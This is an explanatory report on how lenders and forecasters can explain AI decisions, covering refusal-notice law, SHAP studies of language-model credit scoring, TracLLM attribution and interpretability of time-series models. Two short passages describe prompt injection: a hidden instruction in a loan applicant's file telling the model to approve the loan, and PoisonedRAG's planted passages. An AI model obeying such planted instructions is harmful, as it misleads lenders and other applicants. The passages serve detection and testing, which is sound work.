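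The CFPB has withdrawn its more specific advice about AI. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, on decisions based on complex algorithms, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB had told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons weren't the real ones. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes that circular among the withdrawn documents. As the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out, the CFPB didn't question the content of any of the documents when it gave notice of the withdrawal. The requirement for accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it is in the regulation and its official interpretation.

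A rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes. These changes leave the duty to give reasons in place. If anything, they make the notice more important to a refused borrower, who now has one less way to challenge a model under the regulation.

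### A European right to understand the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions made solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this right involves. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the rating.

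An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the woman's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. A company still has this duty if its system is complicated. Trade secrets can limit what it discloses, but they don't justify withholding everything.

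The court also suggested it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly debts had been $300 lower. A lender using a language model can work this out easily by editing that figure and running the model again. It needs to do so several times, though, because an applicant close to the cut-off might get a different answer even with nothing changed.

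Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, if an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it could help a borrower whose application a loan officer also looked at.

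Article 86 is formally in force, but a refused borrower probably can't rely on it until 2 December 2027. Its start date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed parts of the Act, but not the chapter where the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that these rules start on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment.

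Even after that date, many borrowers may not be covered. Under the amended Act, the rules will apply to private lenders' existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt from Article 86 for years.

### US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Bank supervisors also care how a credit model works, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can lose a great deal of money. Their 2011 guidance on model risk covered how banks should develop, test and monitor models. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with a new version, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

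The new guidance still covers testing, monitoring and whether a model is conceptually sound, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC adds that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

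A bank that forecasts defaults with a conventional statistical model has federal guidance on how to validate it. That guidance doesn't apply if the bank uses a language model instead, even though a language model's workings are harder to understand. Under Regulation B, the bank must give a refused applicant accurate reasons whichever model it uses.

### Three language models and a set of old loans

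*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with a conventional credit model on about 396,000 loans made through LendingClub, an online lending platform, between 2007 and 2016. The conventional model is LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

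All four models received the same 21 fields, such as income, loan amount, and debt-to-income ratio. The researchers left out loan dates and addresses, partly so the language models couldn't use outside knowledge of the economy or the area. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans but gave the language models no examples. For each loan, they gave the language models the fields in a prompt and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, along with a brief explanation.

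Given one loan that was repaid and one that wasn't, LightGBM assigned the repaid loan a higher probability of repayment 73% of the time. Gemma did so 67% of the time, Llama 65% and Qwen 61%. Averaging LightGBM's forecasts with Gemma's lowered LightGBM's 73% to 70%.

These are small models from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about what the best current models could do. It also isn't surprising that a model trained on more than 300,000 of these loans did better than models that had seen none. LightGBM's 73% suggests the 21 fields leave a lot about repayment unexplained.

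AlMarri and colleagues then estimated SHAP values for 250 loans. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each field moved the predicted probability of repayment, whether up or down.

| Field | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Length of loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
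| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Open accounts | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Loan amount | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Home ownership | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Grade | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

AlMarri and colleagues see a strong overlap between the models' most important fields. But each language model's ranking of these ten fields has almost no correlation with LightGBM's (between −0.09 and 0.04, calculated from the table). Most of the disagreement comes from grade and sub-grade, which are two versions of the same risk rating (sub-grade B3 falls within grade B). LightGBM relied on the finer version and the language models on the coarser one. If the two are counted as one field, that field ranks first for all four models, and the correlations rise to between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether the models seem to agree therefore depends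 a good deal on how the researcher divides the input into fields.

Qwen's column has a simpler explanation. Its forecasts barely responded to anything, and even its most important field moved them by only 2.5 points.

The rating also causes a problem if a lender wants to use these values in a refusal notice. LendingClub assigned the rating, so an applicant given "grade" as the main reason would learn only that the lender had already judged them risky. That is very close to saying they failed a credit score, which Regulation B doesn't accept as a reason. A lender would have to trace the rating back to the facts behind it. The data also contain no refused applicants, because LendingClub had approved every loan in them.

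### When the model's own account and SHAP disagree

To get the models' own explanations, AlMarri and colleagues gave each language model the name of a field and asked whether that field would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers in detail with the SHAP values for two fields, debt-to-income ratio and sub-grade.

| Model | Debt-to-income ratio | Sub-grade |
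|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Conflict at high ratios | Agreement |
| Llama | Agreement | Agreement |
| Qwen | Agreement | Agreement |

All three models answered that a higher debt ratio counts against the applicant. For Gemma, though, the SHAP values at high ratios were positive, so a heavy debt burden seemed to raise its forecast of repayment. According to the abstract, the models' explanations often fail to match SHAP, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one conflict in six comparisons. The study reports no overall score for the 21 fields or for the explanations the models wrote about individual loans.

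The question was also about lending in general rather than the models' own forecasts. It asked whether debt affects an application, and Gemma's answer could have come from any textbook. Explaining a forecast of a rate cut by explaining why a cut is likely involves the same confusion. A better prompt would show the model a particular application and its own forecast, then ask how that forecast would change if the debt ratio were lower.

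The conflict could mean that Gemma's stated rule doesn't describe how it treats heavily indebted applicants. If so, a refusal notice based on its account might cite a debt ratio that had helped the applicant. The SHAP values could also be wrong. Unlike a self-report, they are calculated from the model's real outputs, but they also depend on several choices the researcher makes.

SHAP replaces each missing field with a substitute value. AlMarri and colleagues took these values from five typical applicants, found by clustering the data. As with Delphi-2M's altered histories, the averages include impossible cases, such as an applicant with grade A and sub-grade F3, or one whose monthly payment doesn't match the size, length and interest rate of the loan.

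Related fields can also produce SHAP values with misleading signs. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate had a positive SHAP value, so it seemed to make repayment more likely. All three language models showed the opposite, as a loan officer would expect, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM may have already accounted for most of the risk through sub-grade, then used the interest rate to make a small correction in the other direction. The SHAP value could therefore describe the model accurately, but it would be absurd to send the applicant a notice saying their interest rate was too low.

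AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM an interpretable baseline, but that label doesn't settle which account is right. They allowed it up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 end points each, too many for anyone to read as they would a small decision tree. Its explanation comes from SHAP, as the language models' explanations do. Even if LightGBM's SHAP values were perfect, they would describe LightGBM, and a language model's account of itself could differ from them and still be accurate.

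A direct test would help more. The lender could take real applications with high debt ratios, lower only that figure, and run Gemma several times on each version. If its forecasts of repayment rose, its own explanation would be right for those applicants, and SHAP would have misled the researchers. If the forecasts fell, the notice shouldn't give debt as a reason, even if it sounds sensible.

### Why attribution is harder on text

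Computing an exact Shapley value requires running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs. Five passages of text give 32 combinations, which is manageable. Twenty fields give over a million, so explaining a single loan application would take 12 days at one second per run. Two hundred passages give far more combinations than any computer could run.

AlMarri and colleagues therefore sampled. Their software put the 21 fields in a random order, switched them on one at a time, and recorded how the forecast changed. It did this for four random orders and filled the gaps from the five typical applicants. They estimate the cost as

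4 orders × 22 steps × 5 applicants = 440 runs per loan

or 110,000 runs for 250 loans. The true number may be nearly twice that, because they also put the work at about 42 steps per order. An older version of SHAP would have needed about 2,205 runs per loan. For LightGBM, even that would be trivial, but for a language model it is a serious expense. Four orders is also a small sample, so the values for one applicant could shift noticeably if the researchers drew four others.

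A real loan application may also include bank statements, payslips and letters, and the lender then has to decide what counts as one input. Single tokens are too small, because deleting a digit only changes the number, and whole documents are too large, because "your bank statement" isn't a specific reason. Sentences or paragraphs are a reasonable compromise, but the same fact, such as an applicant's income, can appear on the form, a payslip and a bank statement. For a refusal notice, it would make more sense to treat the income as one input and remove it everywhere at once.

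Removing the income from a loan application may make a language model respond as though the applicant had withheld it. The fall in the forecast would then reflect the apparent omission, not the effect of the income itself. Delphi-2M had "no event" entries to stand in for a missing diagnosis, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. Replacing the figure with a typical income avoids this problem, as long as the new amount doesn't contradict another document.

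Shapley values divide up a number, but a language model produces text, so the analyst must also choose a number to represent the output. AlMarri and colleagues asked the model for a probability. Another option is to measure how likely the model is to produce the same answer again. For example, removing the passage about missed payments from an applicant's file might lower the probability that the model answers "decline" from 0.90 to 0.60, a drop of 0.30.

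This method works less well for long answers. If the model writes a refusal letter that mentions missed payments, removing the passage about them from the input makes that exact letter very unlikely, even if the model would still refuse the loan in other words. The attribution would then explain the letter's wording rather than the decision. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

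### Searching a long file for the passages that mattered

Simpler methods need much less computation but fail in predictable ways. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. One gives the model a single passage at a time and checks whether it produces the same answer. This misses passages that matter only together. For example, a monthly income of $3,000 isn't alarming by itself, and neither are monthly debts of $2,000, but the combination is. The other method removes one passage at a time and checks whether the answer changes. This misses information that appears twice. If the lender removes an applicant's letter about a missed payment, the answer may not change because the credit report also mentions it.

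Asking the model to cite the passages it used takes only one run. However, text in the applicant's file can mislead the model, and the applicant has a motive to add such text. For example, a document could contain a hidden instruction to approve the loan and cite the payslips as the reason.

TracLLM makes Shapley-style methods cheaper by searching in stages. Suppose a lender wants the four most important passages out of 128:

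1. Divide the 128 passages into eight groups of 16 and estimate how much each group contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the four highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half, which gives eight groups of eight.
4. Repeat until each of the four remaining groups is a single passage.

The group size falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the search takes five rounds and scores 40 groups. If each score comes from ten random orders, the search needs about 400 runs of the model, compared with 1,280 for scoring the 128 passages separately. The saving grows with the length of the file, because doubling the number of passages adds only one round.

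Wang and colleagues found that the search alone wasn't accurate enough, so they changed how it calculates the scores. A passage often matters only when a related one is already present, and averaging over every order dilutes its effect. They therefore average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. They also run several attribution methods and keep the highest score.

The researchers tested TracLLM on six language models and 13 kinds of attack. In one test, an attack called PoisonedRAG planted malicious passages among the documents a model used to answer questions, and TracLLM found 89% of them. This is better evidence than agreement with another attribution method, because the researchers knew which passages were planted. A lender could run a similar test by adding a false report of a missed payment to old applications and checking whether TracLLM finds it.

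The result doesn't carry over directly to refusal notices. An attack works by making one or a few passages decisive, while an ordinary refusal may depend on many small facts. The search returns four passages even if ten mattered about equally. It could also discard an important passage early on if something else in the same group has the opposite effect, such as a pay rise next to a missed payment. Because the method averages only the largest contributions, its scores no longer add up to the whole change in the output. Losing that property, one of the main attractions of Shapley values, matters little for finding a planted passage, but it matters to a lender who has to rank the principal reasons for a refusal.

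### Language models as narrators

A lender could avoid much of this by forecasting with a conventional model, calculating SHAP values for it, and using a language model only to turn those values into a readable letter. The letter would be accurate only if the SHAP values reflect the conventional model and the text reflects the SHAP values.

A language model given a table of SHAP values could still write its explanation largely from general knowledge rather than from the table. Control experiments by Aksu and colleagues and by Mayne and colleagues suggest that a language model can write a helpful account of another model this way, though neither group gave its language model any attributions.

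The danger is greatest where the table is surprising. These invented examples show how a letter could go wrong:

| SHAP value, effect on forecast of repayment | Text of the letter | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, +2 points | "The high interest rate counted against you" | The direction is reversed |
| Age of car, −5 points | No mention | A principal reason is missing |
| Debt-to-income ratio, −6 points | "Your debts would leave you unable to cover an emergency" | The table contains no such reason |
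| Income, −1 point | "Above all, your income is too low" | A minor factor has become the main one |

All four letters would read well, and the first is more plausible than the truth. The second would break the rule against leaving out a principal factor. The error in the third is harder to spot because the factor is correct and only the explanation is made up. An applicant who believed it might build up savings, although the credit model may not use savings at all.

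Lenders can check for such errors more easily than they can check a model's account of its own reasoning, because the table contains the right answer. A reader who hasn't seen the table can list each factor the letter mentions, its direction and its apparent importance, and the lender can compare that list with the SHAP values. A second language model would be a quicker reader, but it might assume that a high interest rate counts against the applicant and so misread a letter that correctly reported the opposite.

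The lender can also test the narrator by changing the table. If the lender reverses the sign of one value or substitutes another applicant's values, the letter should change to match. If the letter still mentions debt when debt is no longer in the table, the narrator is relying on what it learned about lending in training.

In the US, a lender may not need a narrator. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor mattered, so it can write a fixed phrase for each field in advance and print the phrases for the fields with the largest negative SHAP values. The CFPB's sample notice lists reasons that a lender can use where they match the real ones. A narrator is more useful in Europe, where the applicant has to be able to understand how the lender used their data. Even there, a sentence stating what change would have led to approval may help the applicant more than a fluent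 paragraph about SHAP values, and the lender can test that sentence by rerunning the credit model with the change.

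## Numerical forecasts: reading the internals of models that give no reasons

A credit application has named fields, so a lender can explain a model's answer in terms of income or debt even if the model writes no explanation. But a forecast of electricity demand rests on hundreds of readings of the same quantity, few of which mean much alone. The forecasting model also can't give reasons, because it outputs only numbers. A separate language model could write an account from the series and the forecast, but that account would only be a justification.

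The weights of many such models are public, so researchers can remove a component and see whether the forecasts get worse, look for recognisable patterns in the activations, or switch off one pattern and see how the forecast changes.

### Does the language model do any work?

In *One Fits All*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why a network trained on text might help to forecast electricity demand. They froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and trained only smaller parts, such as the input and output layers. They argued that attention in this model behaves much like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the pattern along which a set of data varies most. If daily demand curves differ mainly in the height of the evening peak, the first component is that peak, and one number per day captures most of the difference. Compressing data like this is useful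 for text and numbers alike, which would explain why GPT-2 can process both.

As evidence, Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention with PCA and found that the model behaved similarly. This fits their explanation, but it could also happen if the attention contributed little, because almost any reasonable substitute would then work. In their own results, PatchTST, a transformer with no language training, had a lower squared error than their model on all eight long-term forecasting datasets. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) shows that simplified attention layers can be trained to recover the main component. That makes their explanation more credible, but it doesn't show that GPT-2's layers learned to do this from text.

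Tan, Merrill and colleagues directly tested the language model's contribution in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). They took three forecasters built around language models, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, and made three simpler versions of each: one without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place. They trained these versions and compared them with the originals on 13 datasets, using two measures of error.

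At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and Zhou and colleagues' forecaster in 19. These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because each original was compared with three simpler versions. If all four were equally good, the original would lose to at least one of the others in about 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons, so Zhou and colleagues' forecaster did about as well as its simpler versions. Matching them is still a poor result for a language model that makes the forecaster so much larger and slower. Removing it cut CALF from 180 million parameters to 8 million, and the simpler versions ran up to about a thousand times faster. Giving the language models random weights made no difference to accuracy either, so what they had learned from text wasn't helping.

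In a later, larger study, *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which the language model does help. They trained forecasters on 55 datasets together and tested them on ten of these and on seven new ones. In one design, a frozen GPT-2 received the series in a form matched to its word vectors. The version with GPT-2 had the lowest error on six of the seven new datasets, but on only six of the ten used in training.

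Qiu and colleagues also trained a router that sent each patch of a series either through GPT-2 or around it. The table shows some results for this design.

| Dataset | Average error with GPT-2 | Average error without GPT-2 | Patches sent through GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.268 | 0.255 | 14% |
| Traffic | 0.278 | 0.263 | 21% |
| Exchange rates | 0.389 | 0.407 | 70% |
| Solar (new) | 0.295 | 0.349 | 69% |
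| Nasdaq (new) | 0.635 | 0.922 | 65% |
| ZafNoo (new) | 0.458 | 0.430 | 78% |

GPT-2 helped most on series whose behaviour changes over time, such as share prices, and slightly worsened forecasts for steady ones, such as electricity use. The router mostly followed the same pattern. On ZafNoo, however, it sent most patches through GPT-2 even though the forecasts were better without GPT-2, so heavy use of a component does not prove that it helps.

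Some of the benefit comes from having a large transformer, regardless of what it was first trained on. In a second design, Qiu and colleagues also trained GPT-2's weights. The error on Nasdaq was 0.715 without GPT-2, 0.672 with GPT-2's network trained from scratch, and 0.640 with the weights learned from text, so more than half of the improvement came without any language training.

A more capable language model doesn't reliably forecast better. In *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), error rose when newer and larger models replaced GPT-2. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), which covers chaotic systems such as a double pendulum, reports that a pretrained GPT-2 generally beat a randomly initialized transformer, but that larger language models brought no consistent gain. One would expect larger models to do better if the forecasts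 drew heavily on world knowledge. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It also warns that a test that changes the encoder or the tuning along with the language model compares two different systems.

An explanation of a forecast can mistakenly credit a part of the model that contributes nothing. For example, a vendor might say that GPT-2 recognised a summer peak because it had read about air conditioning. If the forecasts are just as good without GPT-2, that explanation is probably wrong, even if it sounds sensible. Similarly, the PCA account could describe the attention layers perfectly and still explain little about the forecast.

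However, these experiments can't show what a component does in a particular forecaster. Tan and colleagues removed the language model before training their simpler versions, so the remaining parts could learn to compensate. Their results show that a forecaster can work without a language model, but the language model may still have contributed to the original's forecasts. Testing this requires switching it off in the trained model and changing nothing else.

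### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) ran such a test on parts of Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model from the first Chronos family. These parts were much smaller than a whole language model.

Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can store more features than it has activations by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. In an invented example, a layer has two activations but stores three features: a jump in level as the direction (1, 0), a daily cycle as (0, 1) and high volatility as (0.6, −0.8). A series with a jump of strength 2 and volatility of strength 1 gives the activations (2.6, −0.8). The 2.6 mixes both features, so nobody could read the strength of either from it alone. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover the original strengths, 2 and 1.

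Mishra's procedure had four steps:

1. Run Chronos on about 100,000 stretches of data and record the 1,024 activations, x, at a chosen layer.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into 8,192 feature strengths, z, and keeps only the 64 largest, along with a decoder that rebuilds x from them. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version, x̂.
3. Label the features using artificial series with known properties, such as a trend or a jump. Each feature gets the label of the property it correlates with most, or "unknown" if no correlation is strong enough.
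4. Set one feature to zero, rebuild the activations, put them back into Chronos and measure how much the forecast error changes.

In symbols, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where TopK keeps the 64 largest values and the W and b terms are learned. In the invented example, switching off the jump leaves (0.6, −0.8), and the rest of the network continues as if only the volatility were there.

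Only 17.2% of the 49,152 features across six points in the Chronos network received a label. The share was 59.8% at the end of the encoder, which processes the past series, and between 3% and 6% in the decoder, which produces the forecast. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps but fewer than ten to downward ones. This imbalance would be strange in a model that has to forecast falls as well as rises, so it may reflect the labelling more than Chronos itself.

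Mishra then switched off 392 features one at a time, and the error rose every time. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value.

| Position in the encoder | Features tested | Median rise in error | Largest rise | Error before and after removing all the tested features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
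| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| End | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| End, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters to the forecast and that Chronos relies more on detecting sudden changes than on regular cycles. The table gives reasons to doubt both conclusions. In the larger test, the 200 features had almost identical individual effects (standard deviation 0.03), yet removing all of them together changed nothing. It is hard to see why features for seasonality, noise and trend would all matter equally on their own but have no effect when removed together.

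The autoencoder itself is a likely cause, because its reconstruction is imperfect and putting it into Chronos adds some error even when every feature is on. If Mishra compared each result with the untouched model, that error would appear in all 392 tests. Running the reconstruction with every feature on would show how much of the 2.37 comes from this. The starting errors are also puzzling, because they range from 2.61 to 7.05 for what should be the same model on the same kind of data.

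The largest effects in the middle of the encoder are too big to dismiss this way, so something important probably happens there. But Mishra doesn't label the most damaging feature, so its effect is not evidence that Chronos relies on detecting jumps. All the tests except the larger one at the end of the encoder used only 256 stretches of data, with four sampled forecasts for each, and Mishra acknowledges their limited statistical power.

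### Does a forecaster need overlapping features?

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) questions whether forecasting requires superposition. The study used PatchTST, a small model trained separately for each dataset, rather than a foundation model. A single-layer version came close to the published results of deeper versions on most of the benchmarks.

Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders with half to four times as many features as the layer had dimensions. If the layer held many overlapping features, the largest autoencoder should have separated more of them and preserved the forecasts better, but forecast accuracy differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and the largest. Making each of the ten most active features five times stronger moved the forecasts by about 3% of a standard deviation.

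These results support only the conclusion that a model can do well on the standard benchmarks without superposition. They don't conflict with Mishra's, because Chronos has to handle many kinds of series with one set of weights and may need to represent more features. Yıldırım also examined only one set of activations in each model.

The study also cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders can extract features that look meaningful even from untrained transformers. Such features may reflect patterns in the input that almost any network would preserve. Repeating the Chronos analysis on a copy of the model with random weights would show how many of the labelled features come from training.

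### What a model encodes and what its forecast uses

Probes avoid the labelling problem because the researcher chooses the quantity to look for. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated artificial series to study seven concepts:

- trend
- level shift
- dependence of each value on the one before
- random walk
- mixtures of regular cycles
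- cycles that speed up and slow down
- change in variance

They then trained probes on each layer of Chronos and MOMENT, another time-series model, to estimate quantities such as the slope of the trend.

The probes could detect trends, level shifts and dependence on the previous value by about the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to detect in deeper layers, while cycles and changes of speed were the hardest to detect in every layer. Chronos gave better results than MOMENT on every concept.

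Pandey and colleagues' findings on combined concepts are harder to interpret. They report in their abstract that probes do worse when a series combines two concepts, but in their main results they emphasise that adding the activations for two separate concepts gives nearly the same direction as the activations for the combined series. Both could be true, since a small change in direction might spoil a probe's estimate. The close match is weak evidence unless the activations for unrelated series point in clearly different directions.

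A probe may succeed only because the information was already obvious in the input. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) checks for this by comparing probes on Toto, which forecasts measurements from computer systems, with separate models given the raw series. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.766 for identifying how often a system had recorded its measurements, and the best raw-series model scored 0.633. For identifying how many related series were in the input, the probe scored 0.471 and the raw-series model 0.961.

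Mavani and colleagues also mixed in activations from other series that were about to have sudden bursts. This raised the probe's estimate of future bursts, as intended, but didn't consistently make the forecasts burstier. They conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can recover from it. But this probe explained only about 11% of the variation in future bursts, so changing the signal it measured was unlikely to affect the forecast much.

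Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, provide much stronger evidence. They generated pairs of series that had the same random noise but differed in one property, such as the steepness of a trend. They also generated each series' continuation, so they could compare the difference between the two continuations with the difference between the model's two forecasts.

Suppose a steeper trend should raise the next four values by 1, 2, 3 and 4. After subtracting the average, the expected change is r = (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). If the model raises its forecasts by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, its change is q = (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75). The response is

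U = (q · r) / (r · r) = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5

The model's forecast tilts the right way, but only half as much as expected. A negative value would mean that it tilted the wrong way. Yang and colleagues then divided the result by the response of an ideal forecaster that knew the rule behind the series.

The tests covered nine models and seven properties, for 63 combinations. Probes could read the property almost as well as the available data allowed in 42 of them, but the median forecast response was only 0.46. The two measures were far apart for trends.

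| Model | How well a probe reads the slope (1 = as well as the data allow) | How the forecast responds (1 = as expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

The probes could read a trend's slope from Timer-XL's internals but not from TimesFM 3's, yet TimesFM 3's forecasts respond to the slope almost perfectly and Timer-XL's do not. So TimesFM 3 must carry the slope in some form that the probe couldn't read. Neither a successful probe nor a failed one reliably shows whether a model uses a feature.

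To see why a slope that can be read from a model's activations might not affect its forecast, Yang and colleagues calculated what change to the activations would produce the expected response. Making that change directly produced the response in all 63 cases. But a steeper input changed the activations in an almost unrelated direction, and over 99% of that change had no immediate effect on the forecast. The Alpamayo driving model had a similar fault. Its activations registered an obstacle, but its planned path didn't include a stop for it.

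The successful edits don't reveal how the models normally work. When Yang and colleagues paired the expected responses with the wrong inputs, the edits needed to produce those responses were usually just as simple in structure. A researcher who can change the activations freely can make a model produce many forecasts it would never produce by itself.

These tests used artificial series, but Yang and colleagues also added trends to real data. When the added trend was strong, the models' typical response was 0.89 on electricity use and −0.62 on readings from an electrical transformer. The negative response isn't necessarily a mistake, because the test assumes that the added trend will continue, and there may be good reason to forecast that this kind of series will return to its usual level.

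### Explaining a model from outside

If a company offers its forecaster only over the internet, outsiders cannot inspect the model's activations. For such cases, *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the time series themselves instead of on the activations.

For a week of electricity demand, the encoder might produce three active concepts: a morning rise, an evening peak and a sudden drop on Thursday. The decoder rebuilds the week from these, and the black-box model forecasts from both the original and the rebuilt version. The autoencoder is trained to use few concepts, rebuild the series accurately and keep the two forecasts nearly the same. To test an explanation, the researcher rebuilds the week without the concepts marked as important and measures how much the forecast changes.

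Without the comparison of forecasts, the autoencoder would simply describe the data instead of explaining the model. In one of Oublal and colleagues' tests, leaving the comparison out of training reduced the faithfulness score from 2.12 to 1.31.

That score is the squared change in the forecast when the important concepts are removed. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets, and an earlier method, CounTS, on the other two. A large change is good evidence that the forecast depends on what was removed, but the score also favours explanations that remove more of the series. Comparing each result with the effect of removing randomly chosen concepts of the same size would make the scores easier to interpret.

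The method works from outside the model, so it doesn't show what happens inside. Oublal and colleagues define faithfulness as being able to predict the model's output from the explanation, which covers only the model's behaviour. The concepts also come from the autoencoder, so the forecaster may not represent an "evening peak" at all. Using fewer concepts makes the explanation shorter but less accurate, and with too few the rebuilt series no longer resembles the original. Someone also has to supply labelled examples before the concepts get names that people would recognise.

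### What a named feature tells a grid operator or a nurse

Suppose a model forecasts a peak of 1,000 megawatts tomorrow, and a feature labelled "upward jump" was active at two o'clock this afternoon. Switching the feature off lowers the forecast to 940 megawatts. The operator now knows which part of the day to investigate and that the jump added roughly 60 megawatts to the forecast. If a faulty meter caused the jump, the forecast is probably too high.

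If a new factory caused it, the operator can't learn from the feature whether the factory will run tomorrow. The label is also uncertain, because it comes from artificial series and the feature might respond to something else in real demand. The 60-megawatt figure is more trustworthy than the label, provided the researcher has allowed for the autoencoder's error. The operator could also replace the suspicious readings with typical ones and rerun the forecast, without looking inside the model.

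Features used to interpret hospital data should cover several measurements over a period of time. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder for this purpose in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They applied it to models that forecast outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records. Each of the autoencoder's 1,280 concepts has up to four time windows and a short list of measurements. A separate component selects the concepts that matter most to a particular patient's forecast.

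An explanation might therefore read "falling blood pressure and rising lactate, hours 30 to 38". A nurse can check those readings, repeat a doubtful one or notice that a sensor has come loose. This is more practical than a chart that scores thousands of separate readings. Yeo and colleagues also removed the most important readings to see how much the forecasts changed, and their method did better than the alternatives on four of the five models they tested.

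Four clinicians found the concepts plausible, with average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40. These ratings don't measure whether the models use the concepts. The concepts look clinically coherent partly because the autoencoder's training favoured concepts whose measurements belong to a single body system, such as the kidneys or the heart. A language model wrote the concepts' names, which could also be plausible but wrong.

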